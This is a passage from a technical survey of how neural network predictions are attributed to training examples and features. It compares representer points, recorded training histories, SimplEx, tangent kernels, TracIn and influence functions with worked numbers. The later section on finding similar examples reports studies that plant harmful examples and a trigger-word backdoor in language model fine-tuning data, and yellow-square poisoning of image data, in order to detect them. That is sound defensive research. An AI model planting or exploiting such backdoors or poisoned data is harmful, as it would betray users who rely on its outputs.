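This also holds for weights that are zero, so the logit is a sum over i of a coefficient times the similarity Σⱼ |wⱼ|φⱼ(xᵢ)φⱼ(x). This similarity is the ordinary dot product with each coordinate's term multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, so coordinates with zero weight contribute nothing.

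In the earlier case of a single training embedding (1, 3) whose logit must be 1, L1 leads to w = (0, 1/3). A test embedding (2, 1) then has a logit of 1/3. Projecting w onto the span gives (0.1, 0.3) and a logit of 0.5, because the projection gives weight to the first feature, which the model doesn't use. The new kernel compares only the second coordinates and reproduces the model's logit of 1/3 exactly.

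Tsai, Zhang and colleagues tested this on logistic regression with an L1 penalty. For newsgroup posts, they removed the 1 to 5 per cent of training examples with the largest positive scores and retrained. The test score fell by an average of 3.7 with the new kernel, 2.5 with the plain dot product and 2.6 with influence functions. The new kernel also did best on a second text data set and on handwritten digits, and it was at least 25 times as fast as influence functions. These models had no hidden layers, so the features stayed fixed when the training data changed. The result supports the choice of kernel for sparse linear models but doesn't show how well the method predicts retraining in deep networks.

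For the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, the same approach gives two exact explanations of a prediction. Recommender systems use this penalty to obtain a low-rank table of predicted ratings. One can divide a user's predicted rating for a film among other users' ratings of that film, using a similarity between users, or among the user's ratings of other films, using a similarity between films. Both divisions use the same loss derivatives as coefficients and add up to the prediction, so fixing the coefficients doesn't determine how much each rating contributes. Tsai, Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing the division that suits the application or averaging the two similarities.

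They also apply the formula to recommenders trained without the nuclear norm, assuming that the limited rank acts as a hidden penalty. In one example, a model predicts that a user will rate "Star Trek VI" at 3.89. The user's rating of 3 for "Men in Black" has a score of −4.55, and their rating of 5 for "Independence Day" has 3.52. Because λ is unknown, the scores leave out the factor that contains it, so they show only relative importance and don't add up to 3.89.

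The L1 kernel contains the weights it helps to explain. This is legitimate because the formula follows from the condition that training satisfied. But a suitable kernel can produce an exact sum even where no such condition exists. In the three-dimensional example, we can replace K with φ(x)ᵀMφ(z), where M has the rows (1, 0, 1.2), (0, 1, −0.6) and (1.2, −0.6, 2.8). This kernel agrees with K on both training examples. With the same coefficients, 3 and −1, the shares in the test logit become 4.8 and −2.3, which add up to the full logit of 2.5.

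The only reason to choose this M is that it maps the projected weights (2, −1, 0) to w. Such a matrix exists whenever the projection isn't zero. If the third weight were −3, a different M would give a sum exactly equal to the new logit, −0.5. The final training embeddings contain no information about the third weight, so this division of its effect between the examples is arbitrary.

### Keeping the training history

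If the analyst records the training run, there is no need to find coefficients afterwards. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, apply a result about the perceptron from 1964 to the linear layers of deep networks. Let x_t be the vector that enters the layer when the network processes training example t. For the last layer, this is the example's embedding at that moment. Let e_t be the error signal, which is −η_t (the learning rate with a minus sign) times the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. By the chain rule, a step of gradient descent on this example changes the weights by e_t x_tᵀ:

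W_t = W_{t−1} + e_t x_tᵀ

Adding up all the steps, from the initial weights W₀, gives

W = W₀ + Σ_t e_t x_tᵀ, and therefore Wφ(x) = W₀φ(x) + Σ_t e_t (x_t·φ(x))

The sum has one term for each time training used an example, so an example seen in ten epochs has ten terms. It is exact at any point in training, even if the network has not converged or the hidden layers have changed.

In the three-dimensional example, the final embeddings can't show how the third weight came to be 3. Here is one possible history:

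| Source | Error signal | Embedding at the time | Added to w | Share of the test logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | – | – | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| First example, early | 1 | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 2) | 3 |
| First example, late | 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Second example, late | −2 | (1, 1, 0) | (−2, −2, 0) | −4 |
| Total | | | (2, −1, 3) | 2.5 |

The first example's embedding once had a third coordinate of 2, and the weights still contain an update made at that time. The first example's share is now 6 and the second's is −4. Only 0.5, which comes from the initial weights, is attributed to neither example.

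Weight decay shrinks W₀ and all earlier terms at each step, and momentum spreads each term over several steps, but the sum stays exact. With Adam, one would also have to store its scaling factor for each coordinate, and a term would no longer be an error signal times a dot product.

Irie and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 800 ReLU units on handwritten digits for 3,000 steps of 128 images, which gave 384,000 stored vectors per layer. For each test image, they computed the dot products with the stored vectors and summed them by class. In the last layer, the class with the largest total matched the network's prediction for 85 per cent of the correctly classified test images and 60 per cent of the misclassified ones. In the first layer, which compares raw pixels, the figures were 75 and 50 per cent.

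If the sum included the error signals, it would always give the network's answer. Irie and colleagues left them out because weighting the dot products by the length of the error signal showed no consistent pattern, probably because a length doesn't include signs. Their totals therefore measure how similar a test image is to all the stored images of a class, not how much those images contributed to a logit.

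Training the network on photographs of clothing after training it on digits reduced its accuracy on digits from 97 to 45 per cent. In one case, the network mistook a "1" for a "3", and the last-layer embedding of that "1" was most similar to those of dresses, which were class 3 of the clothing data. The terms from the digits all remain in the sum, and leaving out the clothing terms in every layer would restore the weights that recognised the digits. The network therefore forgot because newer terms interfered with older ones.

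One experiment examined a linear layer inside a small recurrent language model trained on Wikipedia text, rather than the output layer. For a test sentence about the "principal role" of a warship, the most similar training passages came from other warship articles and had the words "main", "secondary" and "primary" in the same position. A sentence about a singer with a similar structure was not among them. The examples are plausible, but the comparison again uses only dot products.

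**Memory.** Storing the embeddings for the digit network's last layer takes about 1.2 gigabytes. For GPT-3, with about 12,000 coordinates and 300 billion training tokens, Irie and colleagues estimate 14 petabytes for the inputs of one layer. The error signals of the output layer would take about four times as much, because each has one entry for every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000. A newer model with 4,096 coordinates and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 250 petabytes for its embeddings alone. If the training run is exactly repeatable, one can avoid storing the embeddings by running it a second time and comparing each embedding with the test inputs as it appears.

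The method can't be applied to a finished model without a record of its training. It is more practical for fine-tuning, where the pretrained weights serve as W₀. Storing one embedding of 4,096 coordinates per text for three passes over 10,000 texts takes about half a gigabyte. However, the term W₀φ(x) contains everything the last layer learned in pretraining. This term may be most of the logit, and the method attributes none of it to the fine-tuning examples.

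Tsai and colleagues propose a version that needs less storage, called tracking representers, which keeps one number per example and class. Each time training uses an example, they add the error signal to that example's running total, which becomes its coefficient. If the kernel never changed, the coefficients would reproduce the trained function exactly, apart from its initial values. In practice the features change during training, but they combine the error signals from the whole run with a kernel from a single point in training, such as the end.

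For the history in the table, tracking gives the first example a coefficient of 1 + 3 = 4 and the second −2. With the final embeddings, the shares are 4 and −4, which add up to 0 instead of 2.5. The method leaves out the contribution of the initial weights and the effect of the change in the first example's embedding. In deletion experiments, tracking coefficients still did better than coefficients computed from the final loss derivatives, so they can be useful for ranking examples even when their shares don't add up to the output.

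### Rebuilding the test embedding

SimplEx, the method of Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, avoids the question of where the weights lie. The user chooses a corpus of C examples, which need not come from the training data, and the method approximates the test embedding by a weighted average of their embeddings:

φ̂(x) = Σ_c a_cφ(x_c), with every a_c ≥ 0 and Σ_c a_c = 1

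The method picks the weights a_c that minimise the corpus residual r = ‖φ(x) − φ̂(x)‖, where φ̂(x) is the weighted average of the corpus features. Because the last layer is linear and the weights add up to 1, the logit at φ̂(x) is the same weighted average of the corpus logits, including the constant b. The error in a logit is w·(φ(x) − φ̂(x)), whose size can't exceed ‖w‖r.

None of this requires a penalty, a stationary point or access to the training labels. But if the corpus contains only the two training examples, the three-dimensional example has the same gap as before. The closest average to (1, 1, 0.5) is the second embedding, (1, 1, 0), with a residual of 0.5. That embedding gives a logit of 1 instead of 2.5.

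If we add an example with embedding (1, 1, 1) and a logit of 4 to the corpus, the test embedding lies exactly halfway between it and the second example, and the average of their logits is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The reconstruction is exact, although w is still outside the span of the training embeddings. But the explanation relies on the added example's logit, which comes partly from the same third weight. SimplEx relates one prediction to others without explaining why the network makes any of them.

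Restricting the weights to an average also creates errors that a projection of w doesn't have. A test embedding of (2, 0, 0) lies in the span of the training embeddings, so representer values would add up to its logit of 4. The closest average is (1, 0, 0), which predicts 2. The weights also may not be unique. Crabbé and colleagues point out that if the corpus contains two examples and a third whose embedding is halfway between them, the same test embedding can be 75 per cent of the first and 25 per cent of the second, or half of the first and half of the third. The weights are guaranteed to be unique if no corpus embedding is redundant in this way, which limits the corpus to ℓ + 1 examples.

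Crabbé and colleagues compared SimplEx with representer points on two models: one that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, with a corpus of 100 patients, and a digit classifier, with a corpus of 1,000 images. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for a perfect approximation and 0 for always guessing the average output. SimplEx scored close to 1 on both, and about five corpus examples were enough. Averaging the nearest neighbours in the embedding space was less accurate. Representer points scored about −66 million on the cancer model and −7 on the digits.

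The comparison is unfair to representer points, partly for reasons that Crabbé and colleagues give themselves. They used the formula for the whole training set on a random part of it, and the networks had probably not reached a stationary point. Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer before applying the formula to such a network, but the comparison omits this step. The formula also divides by 2λ, so it multiplies every error by 50,000 for the cancer model (λ = 0.00001), compared with 5 for the digit classifier (λ = 0.1). The comparison shows that one can't use the formula on an arbitrary network without checking its conditions, but leaves open how SimplEx compares with representer points from a properly refitted model.

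The residual can help identify examples that differ from the corpus. Crabbé and colleagues trained a cancer model on American patients and mixed 100 of them with 100 British patients, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. They sorted all 200 from largest to smallest residual using an American corpus, and the British patients tended to come first. This ordering separated the groups better than nearest-neighbour distances did, though not perfectly, because some patients in the two countries were alike.

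A small residual doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. For one misclassified British patient, the American corpus provided similar patients whom the model had classified correctly. In a British corpus, the model had also misclassified the most relevant patient, which would have warned a doctor. The choice of corpus therefore affects the conclusion as well as the size of the residual.

### Reporting the remainder

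The methods divide the same logit of 2.5 in very different ways:

| Method | First example | Second example | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the span | 3 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Same coefficients, kernel built with M | 4.8 | −2.3 | 0 |
| Training history | 6 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Tracking representers | 4 | −4 | 2.5 |
| SimplEx with the training examples as corpus | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The arbitrary kernel leaves the smallest remainder, so a report should specify the kernel and the rule for the coefficients before giving the remainder. The remainder should be the one for the prediction being explained, with its sign and in logit units. An average over the training set isn't enough, because the projection in this example has no error there. Giving the remainder as a percentage of the total size of the shares can also mislead. Here the remainder of 1.5 is 60 per cent of the logit but only 30 per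 cent of the total size of the shares (3 + 2), and adding large shares that cancel would lower the second percentage further.

For a classifier, the remainder matters most in the difference between the logits of the two leading classes. Suppose the first class has a logit of 2.5 in the network but only 1.0 in the projected model, while a rival class, whose weights lie in the span, has a logit of 1.8 in both. The first class leads by 0.7 in the network, but the rival leads by 0.8 in the projected model, so the shares would explain a decision that the network didn't make.

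A report should separate the causes of the remainder where possible. With λ = 0.1, the 1.40 that the regression misses consists of 1.50 from outside the span and −0.10 from the penalty. A smaller penalty would remove the second part, but tracing the first would require a record of training. Without that record, the report should list the 1.50 separately. Spreading it evenly over the training examples, as Sui and colleagues do with their unattributed term, makes the contributions add up to the prediction but hides how much of it the examples fail to explain.

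## How much does an explanation lose by looking only at the last layer?

The training examples' shares can add up exactly to a logit and still omit how those examples shaped the hidden layers that compute the embeddings. Several methods include the hidden layers by comparing gradients instead of embeddings.

### The last-layer kernel inside the tangent kernel

Since a logit is w·φ(x) + b, its gradient with respect to w is φ(x). The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the dot product of two inputs' gradients with respect to all the parameters, which is a sum over the layers:

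K_NTK(x, z) = φ(x)·φ(z) + 1 + (one term for each hidden layer)

The first term is the last-layer kernel K, and the 1 comes from b.

For a hidden layer, let a(x) be the vector that enters it and δ(x) the gradient of the logit with respect to the layer's output before the activation function. The gradient with respect to the layer's weights is δ(x)a(x)ᵀ, so the layer's term is

(a(x)·a(z)) × (δ(x)·δ(z))

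In this factorisation, the first factor compares what the layer receives for the two inputs, and the second compares how changes in the layer's output would affect the logit. In the last layer δ is always 1, so only the first factor remains. In a transformer, a layer's gradient dot product is the sum of these products over all pairs of token positions. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) uses the factorisation to compute exact gradient dot products without building the gradients, which can have billions of entries.

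In the toy network from the beginning, the test input (1.5, 0.5) has a last-layer kernel value of 2 with both training examples. The hidden layer breaks the tie:

| | First example, (0.5, 0.5) | Second example, (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer kernel | 2 | 2 |
| Constant b | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden layer, cat logit | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Tangent kernel, cat logit | 4 | 3.5 |
| Tangent kernel, dog logit | 3.25 | 3.125 |

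The first example is closer to the test input because the raw inputs have a larger dot product. The tangent kernel also differs between classes because δ depends on the class's weights, whereas K is the same for every class.

The rescaling of ReLU units that changes K without changing the function also changes the tangent kernel. Tripling a unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by three makes its term in K nine times as large and its term in the hidden layer's part of the tangent kernel a ninth as large.

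### Influence functions and TracIn

Koh and Liang brought influence functions from statistics to deep learning in 2017. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to all the parameters. If we raise the weight of example i by a small amount ε, the minimum of the loss moves by about −εH⁻¹∇Lᵢ. For a network with one output, ∇Lᵢ = rᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where rᵢ is again the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The output for a test input x therefore changes by

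−ε rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹∇f(x)

Tsai and colleagues point out that this is again a coefficient, −rᵢ, times a similarity, which here is the tangent kernel with H⁻¹ in the middle. H⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the parameters can move without raising the loss much. For the last layer alone, the similarity becomes φ(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹φ(x), which Sui and colleagues use.

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids computing H. It multiplies −ηrᵢ by the tangent kernel at each of several saved checkpoints and adds up the products. Each product approximates how much a training step on example i would have changed the output at that checkpoint.

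| Method | Coefficient of example i | Similarity to the test input |
|---|---|---|
| Representer point selection | −rᵢ/(2λn), often after a refit | last-layer kernel |
| Influence functions | −rᵢ at the end of training | tangent kernel weighted by H⁻¹ |
| TracIn | −ηrᵢ, new at each checkpoint | tangent kernel of the same checkpoint |
| Tracking representers | running total of error signals | any one kernel, such as the final tangent kernel |

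A language model's matrix H is far too large to invert, so researchers approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied such approximations to models of up to 52 billion parameters, up from a previous record of 300 million for a vision transformer. Liu and colleagues' software now handles 110 billion parameters on four GPUs.

### Adding up the whole training run

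Pedro Domingos argued in 2020 that every model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, meaning that its output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, go through the proof. If training proceeds in infinitely small steps, the chain rule gives the rate at which the output for x changes:

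df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ(t) K_t(xᵢ, x)

Here K_t is the tangent kernel at time t. Adding up these changes from the start of training gives the initial output plus one integral for each training example. Domingos writes each of these integrals as a coefficient times the path kernel, his name for the integral of K_t.

Courtois and colleagues object that the coefficient depends on the test input x, because it is an average of rᵢ(t) weighted by K_t(xᵢ, x). The coefficients are fixed in an ordinary kernel machine and in every division that satisfies the axioms of Tsai and colleagues. Strictly, the theorem shows that the network's rate of change is a kernel machine at every moment.

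Real training takes finite steps, so the sum has an error that grows with the squares of the learning rates. For example, the network f(x) = w·v·x has the embedding v·x. Suppose w and v both start at 1, and the network takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.2 on the input 1, whose label is 2, using half the squared error as the loss. Both weights become 1.2, and the output for this input rises from 1 to 1.44.

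| Method | Initial weights | Training example | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer history | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Tangent kernel before the step | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Exact path sum | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0 |

The last-layer history, the method of Irie and colleagues, also sums exactly to the model's output. But because it uses the final embedding, 1.2, it attributes to the initial weights 0.20 of the output that the training example caused by changing the hidden layer. In the exact path sum, each layer accounts for half of the example's total contribution of 0.44.

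Bell and colleagues (2023) made the result exact by replacing the test input's gradient before each step with its average along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) extends this to AdamW, where weight decay gets a separate term that isn't attributed to any training example.

Approximating each average with 100 points reproduced every classification of three small networks. With 10 points, the approximation reproduced only 75 per cent of the classifications of a small transformer. The full set of scores has one entry for each combination of training step, parameter, training example and output, so large models require summing over some of these dimensions in advance.

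The scores can also be summed by layer. In the small transformer, which learned addition modulo 113, the output layer had the most influence while the network memorised the training data. The attention layer and the first linear layer became important later, as the network began to generalise. When Eichin and colleagues copied these two trained layers into a network with otherwise random weights, it generalised within 200 training steps, whereas the original needed almost 2,000 to reach perfect test accuracy. An explanation restricted to the output layer would have missed the layers that mattered most for generalisation.

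An exact sum may still predict the results of retraining poorly. On small image classifiers, the training-example scores from *ExPLAIND* predicted them about as well as TracIn's and slightly worse than TRAK's, and none of the methods did well.

Whether the last layer is enough depends on what the explanation is for. A user may want a surrogate model that imitates the network's outputs, a prediction of what retraining on different data would do, or a list of training examples similar to the input being explained.

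### Imitating the outputs

The last layer can meet this standard perfectly as long as W lies in the span of the training embeddings.

Engel and colleagues nevertheless found that surrogates built on the last-layer kernel imitated two kinds of network rather poorly. Each surrogate was a linear classifier trained on the kernel values between each input and all the training examples. For each test input, they compared the probabilities that the surrogate and the network gave to the correct class. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of test inputs that both models ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in opposite orders.

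| Kernel | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | BERT on grammatical acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.630 | 0.52 |
| Embeddings from several layers | 0.768 | 0.65 |
| Tangent kernel, summed over classes | 0.658 | 0.5 |
| The same, normalised to a cosine | 0.776 | 0.809 |

For BERT, the normalised tangent kernel was clearly the best. Without normalisation, the tangent kernel was about as good as the last-layer kernel, so adding the hidden layers was not enough by itself. For the residual network, adding embeddings from earlier layers worked nearly as well as using gradients.

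Engel and colleagues trained the surrogates on the data set's labels, not on the network's outputs, so training didn't push the coefficients towards those that reproduce W. The value of 0.630 therefore measures how closely a newly trained last layer happens to match the original, not a limit of the last-layer features. An analyst who wants an accurate imitation should project W onto the span, or refit to the network's outputs as in representer point selection.

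Yeh and colleagues reported a Pearson correlation of almost 1 for such a refit. Engel and colleagues object that Pearson correlation can be high without close agreement. Suppose a network gives four test inputs probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99, and a surrogate gives 0.02, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.98. The Pearson correlation is 0.9998, because it mostly reflects the gap between the two low probabilities and the two high ones, but Kendall's τ is only 0.33, because the surrogate reverses the order within each pair.

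The objection is sound, but τ has the opposite weakness. When a classifier is almost certain about most inputs, τ depends largely on the order of probabilities such as 0.9998 and 0.9999, which few users care about. On another measure, how often the surrogate and the network make the same mistakes, the last-layer kernel scored 0.91 for BERT and the normalised tangent kernel 0.67. Test accuracy didn't help in choosing a kernel, because every surrogate in the table was within 0.6 percentage points of its network.

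Computing the tangent kernel took 389 hours on one GPU for the residual network and 1,200 hours for BERT. Random projections of the gradients reduced these times to 1.1 hours and 22 minutes, and τ fell only to 0.737 and 0.800.

### Predicting the effect of retraining

Tsai and colleagues tested several kernels by deleting data and retraining three-layer convolutional networks on four two-class problems, each with about 12,000 training examples. For a given test input, they deleted the training examples that a method ranked as most harmful to the prediction, up to 10 per cent of the data, and measured how much the prediction score rose after retraining. They averaged the results over 50 networks for images and 200 for text, with ten test inputs each.

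| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxic comments | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Representer point selection | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Last-layer kernel, tracking coefficients | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Tangent kernel, tracking coefficients | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| TracIn | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |

With the same coefficients, the last-layer kernel did as well as the tangent kernel on MNIST's handwritten digits, where the difference of 0.08 was well within the margin of error of about 0.5. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it scored only 69 per cent as high as the tangent kernel. It also scored lower on both text data sets, though the margins of error overlap on the news data set.

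Representer point selection did much worse than the tangent kernel, but only partly because it uses just the last layer. Replacing its coefficients with tracking coefficients, while keeping the last-layer kernel, raised the score by 0.93 on MNIST, 0.61 on CIFAR-10, 0.97 on toxic comments and 1.28 on news. Then switching to the tangent kernel added 0.08, 1.00, 0.74 and 0.42, respectively. The coefficients therefore mattered more than the hidden layers on every data set except CIFAR-10. However, this split depends on the order of the two changes. With coefficients from a refit, the tangent kernel scored only 1.88 on MNIST, less than the last-layer kernel's 2.51.

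Tsai and colleagues computed influence functions for text from the last layer only, because the full models had too many parameters. Even with tracking coefficients, the influence functions scored only 0.42 on toxic comments and 0.92 on news. Tsai and colleagues suggest that last-layer gradients are less informative for text. However, the plain last-layer kernel scored 1.34 and 2.14 with the same coefficients, so the weighting by H⁻¹ must account for much of the influence functions' low scores.

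*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) attributes the last layer's weakness on text to what it calls the cancellation effect. All inputs of a text classifier share the features of the late layers, so many training examples get large scores of opposite sign that mostly cancel. A large score then exaggerates an example's importance, because retraining can restore the near balance after the example is deleted.

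The proposed remedy is to apply TracIn to the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. A text's gradient is zero for the embedding of any word it doesn't contain, so the dot product of two texts' gradients includes only the words they share and takes little compute. Each shared word counts according to how similar its two gradients are. These gradients have passed back through all the layers, so they also reflect how the network used the word. The drawback is that two paraphrases with no words in common get a score of zero, unless both contain a special token such as a start marker.

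Recent results for language models support the same conclusion. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on 100 random subsets of each of four data sets. For each method, they summed the scores over each subset and checked how well the sums ranked the subsets by the fine-tuned model's loss on a test example. The table gives the average rank correlation, multiplied by 100.

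| Method | Rank correlation × 100 |
|---|---|
| Last-layer hidden states | 3.9 |
| General text-embedding model | 7.7 |
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 10.0 |
| TracIn | 11.3 |
| LoGra, an approximate influence function | 18.5 |
| AirRep | 26.2 |

The last-layer hidden states did worse than counting words. They scored below 2 on three of the four data sets, and most of their average came from the fourth, in which each answer is labelled safe or unsafe.

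AirRep, Sun and colleagues' method, also takes dot products of embeddings, but its embeddings come from a separate small model. They fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 subsets of data and used the results to train the small model, so that its dot products would predict which subsets help with which test examples. AirRep's success suggests that comparing embeddings can work if they are trained for this purpose, whereas the last layer's features are trained only to predict the next token. However, AirRep's embeddings provide little information about how the language model computes its output, so they are of no use for dividing a logit.

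Gradient methods can predict much better for one particular training run. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 512 short sequences, then repeated the run 50 times, each time leaving out one sequence and keeping everything else the same. Scores from a method that follows AdamW's updates through all layers had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the actual changes in loss. This test removes the randomness between runs that limits the correlations of Sun and colleagues. The test did not include a last-layer method.

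Handwritten digits are the only case so far in which the last layer has predicted the results of retraining as well as the tangent kernel has. In fine-tuned language models, the last layer's hidden states are almost useless for predicting those results.

### Finding similar examples

Hidden states do much better at finding training examples of the same class as a test example. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) compared hidden-state similarity with influence functions on this task, using three data sets with clear classes. Hidden-state similarity had accuracy and coverage between 89 and 100 per cent throughout, and influence functions were consistently worse.

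The same paper fine-tuned models on the training examples that each method selected. Hidden-state similarity led to better models on two of the data sets, and all methods were about equal on the third, a set of math problems. So similarity can work well for choosing training data for a task, even though it poorly predicts how the results of training on different random subsets will differ.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, represents each example by joining the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response. It compares these joined vectors by cosine similarity. Their dot product adds the similarity of the hidden states to the similarity of the gradients, whereas the tangent kernel multiplies two such similarities.

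To test this, Li and colleagues hid 250 harmful examples among 4,750 harmless ones and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the mixture. When the model gave a harmful answer, 99.6 per cent of the 100 highest-scoring training examples were harmful, compared with 42.5 per cent for the best method based on parameter gradients. For a backdoor, where a trigger word at the start of the prompt changes the tone of the answer, the figures were 99.9 and 8.5 per cent. Parameter gradients did worse partly because they tend to be longer for short responses, which distorts dot products. Both of the joined vectors contributed to the result, and taking them from the last layer usually worked well.

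A method can score well on these tests by recognising the hidden examples as a group. Those examples resemble one another and cause the behaviour together, so finding them doesn't show that the method can identify which mattered most.

Last-layer similarity can fail even at this task. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled those images as a single target class. They flagged a test image as poisoned if at least three of its five most similar training images were poisoned. The tangent kernels and the kernel that combines several layers achieved nearly 100 per cent precision and recall.

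The paper lists a precision of 1.65 per cent and a recall of 50.61 per cent for the last-layer kernel. These two figures are probably swapped, because the paper describes a test set with equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, and on such a set a recall of 50 per cent means the precision must be at least about a third. If they are swapped, the method missed about 98 per cent of the poisoned images, and about half of the images it flagged were clean.

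Neural collapse is a likely cause, because it would leave the last layer unable to separate images with a yellow square from images that really belong to the target class. Language models don't collapse in this way, which may be why their hidden states can still reveal a backdoor.

However, similar examples are not always the influential ones. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled data splits to check three gradient-based methods. The examples these methods ranked as influential were relevant on average but did not always contain the linguistic pattern or fact in question. A test that accepts only examples of the same class would count such indirect influences as errors.

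The choice between hidden states and gradients changes which examples a user sees. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven base models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for five tasks. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. For random pairs of training documents, they measured how well one method's scores predict which document another method ranks higher.

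Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent, and accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only for methods from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65 per cent only for text-embedding models paired with methods based on shared words. This low agreement held across models of different sizes.

Schoenegger and Roth looked at individual cases and found that hidden states sometimes group examples by the kind of response rather than by topic. Refusals of unsafe requests, for instance, appeared next to answers about the model's knowledge cutoff date. The comparison doesn't show which family of methods is right, since it involved no retraining. But it does rule out saving compute by picking candidates with hidden-state similarity and then ranking only those with an influence function. The two methods often rank different examples highly, so the first step could discard the examples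 that the influence function would have ranked highest.

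## How does the linear last layer help attribute a prediction to features and inputs?

Dividing a logit among training examples requires coefficients and a kernel, and it can leave a remainder. Dividing it among the last-layer features requires only the weights and one embedding:

w·φ(x) + b = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + b

The product wⱼφⱼ(x) is feature j's contribution to the logit. These products and the constant add up exactly to the logit for every input, whether or not the weights lie in the span of the training embeddings. Rescaling a coordinate doesn't change its product, because the weight shrinks as the activation grows, but rotating the embedding space can change the individual products.

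### Contributions relative to a baseline

A claim that a feature raised a logit compares the logit with its value at some baseline embedding. The products wⱼφⱼ(x) use an embedding of zeros as the baseline. An analyst can choose any other embedding φ′ instead, and two well-known attribution methods then give the same result.

To compute Shapley values, which come from game theory, we start with every feature at its baseline value, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the logit. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders. In a linear model, switching feature j changes the logit by wⱼ(φⱼ(x) − φ′ⱼ) in every order, so this is its Shapley value.

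Integrated gradients, the method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the change in each feature. The gradient of a logit with respect to φⱼ is wⱼ everywhere on the line, so the result is again wⱼ(φⱼ(x) − φ′ⱼ).

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a more general result for attribution methods that meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the change in output from a fixed baseline, a feature the model ignores must get zero, and the attributions for a sum of models must equal the sum of the attributions for each model. For a smooth model, every such method gives the gradient times the input's difference from the baseline, plus a remainder that is zero if the model is linear.

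Attribution methods no longer agree once the features pass through a nonlinear layer. For the toy network's raw inputs (1.5, 0.5) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes 2.25 of the cat logit of 2.5 to the first input and 0.25 to the second, while Shapley values attribute 2.375 and 0.125. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

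Even on the last layer, the Shapley result requires a fixed baseline. Some versions instead replace a missing feature with its expected value given the features already known. Suppose two features are always equal and average zero, and the weights are (1, 0). For the embedding (2, 2), a baseline of zero gives contributions of 2 and 0. The conditional version gives 1 and 1, because knowing either feature reveals the other. The second feature therefore gets half the credit even though its weight is zero. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) shows that if the features are independent, the conditional version gives wⱼ times the difference between the feature's value and its mean.

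### Choosing the baseline

The table splits up the toy network's cat logit for the test input using three baselines. The input's embedding is (2, 0, 1), and the weights are (1, −1, 0.5).

| Baseline | First feature | Second feature | Third feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean of the training embeddings: (1, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Second training example: (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

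The contributions sum to the difference between the test logit and the baseline logit, so the constant b cancels. The second feature is inactive for this input, so it contributes nothing when the baseline is zero. When the baseline is the average training example, the feature's absence is evidence for "cat", because the feature lowers the cat logit when it is active.

Zero is a natural baseline for pooled ReLU features, where it means that a unit was inactive everywhere in the image. It is less natural in a language model with RMSNorm, which gives every vector the same length before rescaling by γ, so no text has an embedding of zeros. Using the embedding of a real reference text as the baseline avoids this problem.

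Attributions relative to a zero baseline also depend on how the network encodes a feature. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two digit classifiers that computed the same function, one for pixels between 0 and 1 and the other for pixels between −1 and 0. Integrated gradients gave them different attributions with a zero baseline, but matching ones with a black image as the baseline. Similarly, in the last layer, we can add 10 to a feature on every input and subtract 10wⱼ from b without changing any logit. This changes the feature's contribution relative to zero by 10wⱼ, but not its contribution relative to the mean.

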